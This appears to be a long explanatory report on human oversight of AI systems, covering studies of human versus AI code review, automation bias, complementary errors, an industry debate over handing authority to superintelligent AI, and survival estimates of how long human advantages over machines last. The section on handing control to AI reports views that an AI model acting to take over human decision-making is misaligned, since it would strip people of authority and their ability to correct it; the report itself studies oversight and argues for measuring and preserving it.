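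*The End of Code Review*, a position paper from June 2026, argues that human review of AI-written code "provides no genuine assurance", because people notice surface problems but often miss deep errors of logic. Yang and colleagues don't support giving up human review, since even the best AI reviewer missed a fifth of the bugs that people had caught. They also cite evidence that adding AI comments doesn't automatically make people better reviewers. In a controlled experiment, expert developers who received such comments found a larger number of minor problems but not of serious ones, and saved no time.

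### Knowing what people want

*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) reaches almost the opposite conclusion, that AI reviewers are the superficial ones. The study looked at instruction files, in which a software team tells its AI agents how to work on a project. It found that 19.0% of the AI reviewers' comments were about formatting, compared with 2.8% of the humans'. Comments pointing out that something was missing made up 24.6% of the humans' total and 5.4% of the AI's. When both had reviewed the same AI-written file, people raised a concern that the AI had missed in 109 of 139 cases (78%).

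The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A patient enough reader can find a deep logic error because it is in the code. Whether an instruction file needs another rule depends on what the team wants, which may not be written down anywhere. This explanation fits the seven planted errors that every system missed in Litvak's experiment, since Litvak made all seven by deleting information from a paper. However, no people took that test, and they might have missed the omissions too.

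The researchers also gave three AI agents the whole project and asked them to review changes on which people had raised 1,912 concerns. The agents reproduced between 1.3% and 3.9% of them. These rates may understate how useful the agents' reviews were, because an agent got credit only for raising the same concern in the same direction. A different but equally useful comment received no credit. Some of the concerns may also have come from an earlier conversation or a reviewer's own preference, and no one could find those by reading the files.

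Humans' advantage in context therefore comes partly from having more information. When Yang and colleagues repeated their test on a large company's private code, the AI reviewers' performance fell by up to 25.5%, partly because confirming the bugs more often required knowledge of the project. Similarly, when a bank's computer refuses a loan, the applicant may ask for a human to reconsider and explain that the missed payments all date from a stay in hospital. A person who hears this explanation will judge better than a computer that hasn't received it, even if the computer is better at assessing risk. But information can't explain the whole advantage, because adults were also far better than GPT-6 Astra at inferring people's motives from photographs and videos that both could see.

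### Being there to stop the machine

An emergency stop works only if somebody is close enough to press it and notices in time that something is wrong. People still have an advantage here because they can go almost anywhere and use their hands. A technician can open a cover and feel whether a part is loose, and even Waymo depends on people to go out and close car doors.

It is less certain that a person will notice a problem in time. In 2017 Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control from an automated car when there was no emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At 31 metres per second, or about 70 miles an hour, a car travels between 59 and 797 metres in that time. A driver who was physically present but slow to take over would be no help if the car were about to hit something.

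Many of the systems that Article 14 covers also have no single location where a person could be present. A program that ranks job applicants may run on computers in several countries, and its "stop" button sends a command that other software has to carry out. For such systems, being physically present matters much less than knowing when to press the button.

### What happens when people get wrong advice

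Most of these tests measured people and machines separately. In practice, an overseer usually sees the machine's answer before deciding, and often accepts it when it is wrong.

In early 2026 Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School published experiments in which 1,372 people answered questions that have a tempting wrong answer. For example, if Mark and Adam's ages add up to 28 and Mark is 20 years older, how old is Adam? Many people say 8, but the answer is 4. Participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly instructed to be wrong on some questions. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and fell by 15 points when it was wrong. Those who consulted it followed its wrong answers about four times in five.

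Expertise makes people less likely to be misled by an AI's wrong suggestions, but many experts still are. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in Cologne asked 27 radiologists to assess breast X-rays, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

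The broadest evidence on whether people and AI do better together is Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* They combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. This gave 370 comparisons. They expressed each one as Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (team's average score − average score of the better one alone) ÷ standard deviation

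Overall, human-AI teams did a little worse than the better partner alone (−0.23), but better than people alone (0.64). AI advice therefore usually improved people's results, though they were usually still worse than the AI's own.

The average hides a large difference. Where people alone were better than the AI, teams beat both, with a g of 0.46. Where the AI alone was better, adding a person reduced performance, with a g of −0.54. In one experiment, people and an AI system classified pictures of birds and also tried to spot fake hotel reviews:

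| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task know when to overrule the AI, while people who are bad at it don't. In over 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

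This is bad news for oversight that depends on human skill, because machines have overtaken people at many tasks since June 2023. The experiments predate most of today's language models, and about 85% of the comparisons involved choosing from a fixed set of options. On tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or a picture, teams seemed to do slightly better than the person or the AI alone, but there were only 34 such comparisons and the gain could have been chance. Repeating the review with current models would show whether the pattern still holds when the AI can answer questions about its advice.

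### Why a weaker checker can still help

A person who is worse than the machine overall can still catch some of its mistakes, as long as the two make different ones. Suppose a machine checks a large number of products and misses 5% of the faults, and a person then checks everything and misses 20%. If their errors are independent, the share of faults that both miss is

0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01

Out of 1,000 faults, the machine misses 50, and the person finds 40 of those. This leaves 1% of the faults undetected instead of 5%, even though the person is four times as likely as the machine to miss any given fault.

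The calculation depends on the person being just as good with the machine's 50 misses as with all the other faults. Usually some faults are harder for everyone. In each row of this table the person still misses 200 of the 1,000 faults, but the share of the machine's misses among them changes:

| Share of the machine's misses that the person also misses | Faults left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
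| 20% (independent errors) | 10 |
| 60% | 30 |
| All | 50 |

In the bottom row the person finds 800 faults and adds nothing, because the machine had already found every one of them.

Deferring to the machine has much the same effect. If the person accepts four-fifths of the machine's "no fault" verdicts without checking, 40 of its 50 misses go through. The person checks the other ten and misses two, so 42 faults remain. An employer who wants the full benefit should have the person check before seeing the machine's verdict.

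In Yang and colleagues' study, the AI missed 20.4% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 35.8% of those that people found only later. If human and AI reviewers made independent errors, the two rates would be the same. Bugs that are hard for people are evidently harder for AI too, which reduces the gain from combining human and AI review. Most of that gain remains, since the AI still found nearly two-thirds of the later bugs.

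AI reviewers resemble one another more than human reviewers do. Kim and colleagues found that pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' points were ones no human had raised. Coding agents also find similar kinds of bugs, according to *PROBE* (2026). They tend to find logic errors with subtle effects, while maintainers more often fix visible failures and mismatches between a program's behavior and its description. Adding a person to an AI reviewer should therefore bring in more new findings than adding another AI. Additional AIs can still help considerably, since in Litvak's experiment the other systems together found 22 of the 29 errors that the best one had missed.

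Postiglione and colleagues tested the idea by combining human and program judgements of the same videos. On a standard collection of deepfakes, the pooled human ratings were 89.0% correct and the pooled programs 86.9%, while an equal mix of both reached 94.1%. The mix did better because people's most common error was to judge fakes as real, while the programs' was to judge real videos as fake. On the home videos, the pooled programs were only 60.7% correct. Adding them lowered the human score from 92.8% to 92.4%, so a weaker checker that makes different errors still has to be reasonably accurate to help.

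Doctors and AI systems also complement each other. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups of people and AI models were more accurate than groups of either alone, because people and models made different mistakes.

These successes came from combining judgements by a rule, not from leaving the final decision to one person, so they don't contradict Vaccaro and colleagues. The bird and hotel experiments show how much this difference matters. If the person's and the AI's errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 5% of the birds (0.27 × 0.19) and 12% of the hotel reviews (0.27 × 0.45). Someone who always knew which of them to believe would then score 95% and 88%, but the actual teams scored 90% and 69%. On the hotel reviews, people could have improved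 on the AI's answers, but they couldn't tell when they were right.

The 1% figure also leaves out false alarms. Two checkers raise more of them than one, and someone has to investigate each. If there are so many that people begin to ignore warnings, the extra checker can do harm.

### Skill and authority

All this evidence concerns whether people make the results more accurate, but accuracy is not the only reason to keep a person in charge. A patient may refuse an operation even though the surgeon knows far more about medicine. The patient has that right because it is their body, and would still have it if the surgeon were a machine.

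In November 2026, AI leaders confused these two reasons or accused one another of confusing them. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand authority to superintelligent AI and think that in many cases it should. Supporters argue that AI's greater skill would justify this. Once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, they say, people should drive far less, if at all. They argue that if AI also becomes better than any person at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to hand over control would be irrational or even unethical.

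Their opponents mostly replied with arguments about who should have authority. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept "a 'handover' of society to AI", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Neither reply depends on people making better decisions than AI. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, appealed to authority most directly, saying that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity and not to robots.

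Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that he wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Mills also quotes him as saying earlier that there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) argued on 5 December that support for a handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from what other Anthropic leaders have said.

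The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that Ball sees a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. In his view, people share this belief because the change seems inevitable, not because they think it is good. A forecast that machines will become more skilled doesn't settle who should be in charge, though people often treat it as if it did.

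We can tell the two reasons apart by asking whether the person should keep the role if a machine proved better at it. The bank employee checking faces probably shouldn't, because the bank only wants to know whether the customer is genuine. Many people would say that a voter or a judge should. Many roles involve both reasons. Deciding who receives a donated kidney takes skill in estimating how long each patient would live with it, but even a perfect estimate wouldn't settle whether younger patients should come before those who have waited longest, which is a question of authority.

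Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is hard to apply to such cases, because a long series of delegated tasks can amount to governing. If a ministry lets AI draft its budget, rank its projects and write the summaries that the minister reads, the minister may decide very little even while signing everything.

Authority is therefore of little use without some skill. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose biggest fear is that within five to twenty years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore". People in that position could still hold every office and sign every order. Article 26 of the AI Act requires organisations to give oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority". Overseers need enough competence to understand what the machine proposes, to find out whether its account is true, and to refuse, but they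 needn't be better than the machine at its task.

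## How long should a remaining human advantage be expected to last?

An organisation that puts competent people in charge of an AI system has to guess how long their competence will be enough. Past claims about what machines cannot do can inform that guess, because each describes a human advantage at a known date. The table lists the claims whose outcomes are clear enough to count. A dash marks a level the claim did not concern, and "already" means there had been a first demonstration by a machine before the claim.

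| Claim | Made | Kind | First demonstration | Reliable performance | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No program can choose the right meaning of "pen" (Bar-Hillel) | 1960 | In-principle | 2022 | 2022 | 2022 |
| No digital computer can solve riddles (Dreyfus) | 1965 | In-principle | 2011 | 2023 | 2023 |
| The same for ill-structured problems | 1965 | In-principle | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
| The same for translation that uses context | 1965 | In-principle | 1990 | early 2020s | 2006 |
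| The same for faces | 1965 | In-principle | 1973 | 2014 | 2017 |
| Digital computers will get only a little way with chess (Dreyfus) | 1965 | In-principle | Already | 1997 | late 1970s |
| The same for go | 1965 | In-principle | 1968 | 2016 | 1980s |
| The same for hard theorems | 1965 | In-principle | Already | 2025 | 2026 |
| Hand-written rules cannot handle the non-formal area (Dreyfus) | 1965 | Method | Open | Open | Open |
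| Programs cannot read distorted words (CAPTCHAs) | 2000 | Method | 2003 | 2014 | by 2014 |
| Computers cannot turn left across traffic (Levy and Murnane) | 2004 | Method | 2007 | mid-2020s | Open |
| Programs cannot sort cats from dogs without a major advance (Asirra) | 2007 | Method | 2008 | 2015 | 2015 |
| Machines cannot learn from as little data as children | 2018 | Method | Open | Open | Open |
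| Text cannot teach a model that things on a table move with it (LeCun) | 2022 | Method | 2022 | 2022 | 2022 |
| Language models alone will stay weak at everyday physical and psychological matters (Marcus) | 2022 | Method | Open | Open | Open |
| Models trained on human text cannot find things out by experiment (one reading of Gopnik) | 2025 | Method | 2026 | 2026 | Open |
| Larger models will not be enough for children's picture puzzles (BabyVision) | 2026 | Method | 2026 | Open | Open |
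| Cooks, gardeners and receptionists are safe for decades (Pinker) | 1994 | Timing | – | – | Held |
| Recognising a bird will take five years (Munroe) | 2014 | Timing | 2014 | – | – |
| Four first dates between 2021 and 2026 for taxis, conversation, parcels and home robots (Brooks) | 2018 | Timing | Held | – | – |
| No driverless taxis with free choice of stops before 2032 (Brooks) | 2018 | Timing | – | – | 2024 |
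| Image generators will fail the five-prompt bet (Vitor) | 2022 | Timing | 2025 | – | – |

Forecasters set the deadlines for their own timing claims, so how long a claim lasts reflects that choice more than the progress of machines. Of the eight timing claims that have been settled, five held, for periods of three to twenty years, and three failed. The other 17 claims had no deadline, so they are more useful for estimating the rate at which claims fail.

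### Two ways to estimate a lifetime

Averaging the lifetimes of the refuted claims would ignore the open ones, one of which has lasted 61 years. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends. They solve it with a survival curve, which lines up all the cases by age instead of by calendar year. At each age when machines refuted a claim, one works out what share of the claims still standing fell, subtracts it from 1, and multiplies the results:

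S = (1 − d₁ ÷ n₁) × (1 − d₂ ÷ n₂) × …

Here n is the number of claims still standing just before that age, and d is the number refuted at that age. An open claim is counted in n up to its present age and is then dropped without being counted in d.

If a claim counts as overturned only once machines perform the task reliably, two of the 17 claims were overturned within a year, so 88% (1 − 2/17) survived. Two of the claims still open are less than eight years old, which leaves 13 to count at eight years. One of those was overturned at that age, which lowers the estimated share surviving to 81% (0.88 × (1 − 1/13)). The estimate falls below 50% after 51 years.

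A simpler method assumes that claims fall at a constant rate, whatever their age:

r = refutations ÷ total claim-years = 13 ÷ 548 ≈ 0.024 a year

A claim that stood for ten years adds ten claim-years, whether or not machines later refuted it. If claims are refuted at a constant rate of r per year, the share still standing after t years is e^(−rt). The philosopher Toby Ord fitted this curve to the failures of AI agents on long tasks in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He preferred it partly because it has only one parameter.

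| Level required | Refuted | Claim-years | Constant rate | Standing after 5 years (curve / constant rate) | Half gone after (curve / constant rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | 12 of 15 | 285 | 4.2% a year | 53% / 81% | 8 / 16 years |
| Reliable performance | 13 of 17 | 548 | 2.4% a year | 88% / 89% | 51 / 29 years |
| Reliable and in ordinary use | 11 of 17 | 554 | 2.0% a year | 94% / 91% | 57 / 35 years |

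Part of a year counts as a full year, and approximate dates are treated as single years (2022 for the early 2020s, 2025 for the mid-2020s). Ordinary use counts only after machines also became reliable, because weak go programs were on sale decades before one beat a champion.

How long a human advantage lasts depends greatly on the level of performance required of the machine. Half the advantages had met a first counterexample within eight years, but machines took about fifty years to match people reliably. The shorter figure is relevant to a website that relies on a CAPTCHA, because a program that succeeds only occasionally can defeat it. An employer who relies on a human reviewer can use the longer one.

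Reliable machines refuted in-principle claims at a rate of 1.9% a year and method claims at 4.2%. One would expect the opposite, because any machine at all can refute an in-principle claim. The difference is probably due to when the claims were made. All the in-principle claims in the table date from 1960 or 1965, when computers had very little computing power, and all but one of the method claims date from 2000 or later. The exception, a claim about hand-written rules, accounts for 61 of the 119 claim-years for method claims and has lasted partly because researchers stopped trying to refute it. Without it, the rate for method claims rises to 5 ÷ 58, or 8.6% a year.

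### Why these figures mislead

Seventeen claims is a small sample, and the claims are not independent. Eight come from one paper by Dreyfus. Neural networks trained on text overturned four in 2022 and 2023, which is closer to one event than to four. Claims that famously failed are also over-represented, which makes the estimated rates too high.

Mixing easy and hard claims can also make it look as though a claim becomes safer with age. At the level of first demonstration, seven of the 15 claims fell within three years, one in the eighth year, and no more until the twenty-fifth. A similar slowdown would appear if 50 claims each had a 50% chance of falling in any year and another 50 had a 2% chance. In the first year, 26 of the 100 would fall. By the fifth year, almost all the easy ones would be gone and only about 5% of the remainder would fall, although no claim had become safer. *Within-task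 hazards of AI agents* (2026) makes this point against readings of AI agents' success rates, and demographers have known it since the 1970s. A human advantage that has lasted a long time may be one that is hard for machines to match, or it may be about to end.

The most serious problem is that the pace has changed. Four of the 13 refutations by reliable machines came in 2025 and 2026, during 11 claim-years. That is a rate of 36% a year, compared with 1.7% before 2025. With only four cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 90%, but other measurements also show faster progress. Wiblin cites an index of about 40 benchmarks that shows the best models improving two to three times as fast since September 2024 as in the two years before.

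Progress in robotics sped up later and more sharply. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (Yang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) places 44 robot-control programs and the tasks from four simulated benchmarks on a single scale, so that programs tested on different tasks can be compared. The best available programs improved about ten times as fast after June 2026 as before. On a task where the best program of 2022 succeeds half the time, the best program of October 2026 would succeed about 95% of the time.

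### How long benchmarks last

Benchmarks provide more cases, and each has a release date and often a human baseline. The lifetimes of the older benchmarks in the table come from Meta AI's *Dynabench*, and SuperGLUE's comes from VentureBeat's *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance*.

| Benchmark | Task | Time to human level |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Reading handwritten digits | About 18 years |
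| ImageNet | Naming objects in photographs | About 6 years |
| GLUE (2018) | Understanding sentences | About 1 year |
| SuperGLUE (2019) | The same, but harder | A little over 1 year |
| GPQA (2023) | PhD-level science questions | 15 months, from near guessing to expert level |
| SimpleBench (2024) | Everyday trick questions | Close after about 18 months |
| BabyVision (January 2026) | Children's picture puzzles | Within 4 points after 6 months, with Python |
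| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Games without instructions | About 6 months |

The GPQA figure comes from the International AI Safety Report, as reproduced in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026). A researcher on Epoch AI's podcast episode *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* said that most benchmarks now last months and really good ones may last a year or two.

Many studies measure saturation, which is different from matching human performance. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the best models have scores near the highest anyone has reached and too close together to tell the models apart. By this definition, 29 of the 60 language benchmarks they studied showed strong saturation. But models can pass the human score while their scores still differ, and they can also cluster well below it. Yang and colleagues call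 a robot benchmark saturated when the best program has at least an even chance of success on 90% of the tasks. Their hard benchmarks reached that point within 7 to 21 months, but a 50% success rate would be too low for a person working in a kitchen.

Famous benchmarks are also a biased sample. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) found results from three or more dates for only about half of 3,765 benchmarks, so nobody knows how long the human advantage lasted on the rest.

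Researchers also build new tests around whatever current models do badly. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) recommends this because a test that every model passes is no use for comparing them. In one example, the author's colleagues laid out the labelled parts of an IKEA kit and asked models at which step of the manual each part first appears. The best model scored around 40%, while people could apparently do the task in well under half an hour. A gap found by searching for model weaknesses is likely to close sooner than an ordinary human advantage, partly because publishing it gives developers something to work on.

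Some gaps last longer. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that the best model scored 50.1% at reading analog clocks, compared with 90.1% for people, in a year when models were winning gold medals in mathematics.

### A planning rule

Suppose an organisation starts today to replace an oversight procedure that depends on a human advantage, and the replacement takes L years. If such advantages lapse at a constant rate r, the chance that this one survives until the replacement is ready is e^(−rL). The chance of being caught out is therefore

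P = 1 − e^(−rL)

Take a company that has AI write inspection reports on bridges from drone photographs. A reviewer compares each report with the pictures and looks for damage that the AI missed or misread. Replacing her would take two years, because the company has to find another check, test it, and persuade its clients and insurer to accept it. Nobody knows the right r for her job, so it makes sense to try several:

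| Basis for r | r a year | Caught out if L is 2 years | Caught out if L is 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 claims, reliable performance | 2.4% | 5% | 1% |
| Method claims since 2000 | 8.6% | 16% | 4% |
| Refutations of 2025 and 2026 | 36% | 52% | 17% |
| A benchmark that lasts 18 months on average | 67% | 74% | 28% |

The two lower rows seem closer to her situation. In October, people were still far ahead at inferring what pictures imply, but their lead on children's picture puzzles nearly disappeared within six months. But few developers train models specifically to find cracks in bridges, and a benchmark that everybody competes on attracts much more effort.

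The company cannot change r, but it can shorten L. To keep the risk below 10%, L must be less than 0.105 ÷ r, which is more than four years at the lowest rate and about three and a half months at 36%. If the company waits until the reviewer has lost her advantage before it starts looking, it will have no working check for all of L.

In practice, the advantage shrinks gradually, although the formula treats it as vanishing on one day. A reviewer who is worse than the AI overall still helps if she catches some of the errors it misses, so the formula is too pessimistic about reviewers whose errors differ from the AI's. This suggests that the company should measure how often reviewers catch errors the AI misses.

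### Forecasts that can turn out wrong

A forecast is more useful for planning if it states a probability and a test. Ajeya Cotra, who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, published ten such forecasts in January 2026. In each of five areas, she named one task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence (2026) gives her scores as of 13 August:

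| Area | 80% task | Status in August | 20% task | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Pokémon, as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Slay the Spire 2, like a top player | Not yet |
| Logistics | A child's birthday party for about 20 | Unclear | A wedding for 100 | Not yet |
| Video | A coherent four-minute story | Close | A ten-minute film fit for a festival | Not yet |
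| Game design | A simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | An excellent ten-hour text adventure | Not yet |
| Mathematics | The hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Done | A paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

Cotra's pairs of easy and hard tasks are more informative than ten separate guesses would be, because they test her sense of the range. That sense would have been good if AI had done all the easy tasks and none of the hard ones by December. In August she thought AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics furthest ahead and logistics and video roughly on schedule. It was unclear whether AI had met the journal paper milestone, because it had found the theorems but, according to several people, could not explain them well enough.

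Forecasts stated as probabilities can also be scored. One common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Someone who knows nothing about the subject can score 0.25 by answering "50%" to every question, so a forecaster with a higher average has done worse than that.

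Cotra's exercise has weaknesses that a company could avoid. Two AI models did much of the scoring. She chose tasks that were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI. The wording of the Slay the Spire task changed between January, when it required results comparable to a top player's, and August, when it added that the player had practised for 50 hours. Planned Obsolescence reports that, for the year before, she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark and greatly underestimated revenue, predicting $17 billion a year when the actual figure was $30.5 billion.

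Even a careful forecast can go out of date within weeks. Yang and colleagues predicted that robots would saturate RoboDojo, the hardest of their benchmarks, around September 2027, with a 95% interval from April 2027 to January 2028. They based this on programs whose results they could analyse task by task. The best of these averaged 42%. Their paper also mentions that Claude Fable 5.2, a general model with no training on robots, had just scored 65%, according to Anthropic.

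The bridge company can measure the reviewer's advantage regularly instead of forecasting how long it will last. Every three months, it could collect 50 faults that the AI had missed, either real ones found by engineers on site or planted ones, and mix them into her normal work. If she catches 40, her rate is 80%, give or take about 11 percentage points, so a fall to 50% would be easy to detect. The company should decide beforehand at what rate it will stop relying on her. It should also decide what will replace her, such as a second AI system from another developer together with site visits to a random sample of bridges, because otherwise it is likely to discuss a bad result without changing anything.

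### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah regulators have set up a trial in which physician review decreases in stages. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which AI issues first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves each prescription beforehand for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, physicians review prescriptions only after the AI issues them, and later they check a weekly sample. Nolla's medical adviser gave a similar account in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

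On this description, review becomes less strict because enough patients have been seen. But a hundred uneventful cases are weak evidence of safety. If the AI makes a dangerous mistake in 3% of cases, there is still about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100 cases (0.97¹⁰⁰).

Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a stricter account. To move on from the first stage, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and must not have missed a single "hard stop", such as a pregnant patient, across hundreds of cases. Two physicians must also approve each prescription at first, and a severe adverse event immediately sends every prescription back to human review. Under the planning rule, that makes L close to zero, provided that the company keeps enough physicians available.

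Agreement is still not quite the right measure, because it doesn't show who was right when the physician and the AI differed, or how many of the AI's mistakes the physicians caught. The physicians also see the AI's recommendation before they decide, and people who do that tend to accept wrong answers, so a high rate can mean either that the AI is good or that the physicians have stopped checking its recommendations. Planting a few bad recommendations would help distinguish these cases.

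Utah sensibly changed the rules in a separate pilot for repeat prescriptions. At first, the company Doctronic could move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total. Now it must complete 250 in each group of medicines before review becomes lighter for that group, so a long run of easy cases in one group cannot reduce review in another.

### The case against forecasting

Narayanan's doubts about predicting which abilities machines will match apply equally to predicting when. Informed people have recently changed their minds in less time than a typical planning cycle. Wiblin recalls that the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as slop in October 2025 and expected another decade of work on them. Two months later Karpathy compared them to a powerful alien tool, a view that would have called for a very different plan.

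A more specific objection to the planning rule is that it can give anything from 5% to 74% for the same reviewer, depending on the choice of r. A manager who wants to keep a cheap procedure will choose an r that gives a low figure, and the formula then makes a guess look like a calculation. This could do harm if the company skips its tests because 5% seems reassuring.

This is a good argument against trusting any single value of r, but a weaker one against forecasting at all. A company that keeps its reviewer without asking how long she will be useful is in effect assuming that r is zero, the one value the record rules out. It is better to depend on the forecast as little as possible. If the company tests its reviewer every three months and can switch to a substitute within weeks, it hardly matters whether r is 8% or 36%.

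Testing is also limited because somebody must know the right answers. An engineer can determine what is wrong with a bridge by inspecting it. When an AI produces a long proof or a plan for a whole economy, there may be nothing comparable to inspect, and testers can plant only the mistakes that a person was able to think of.
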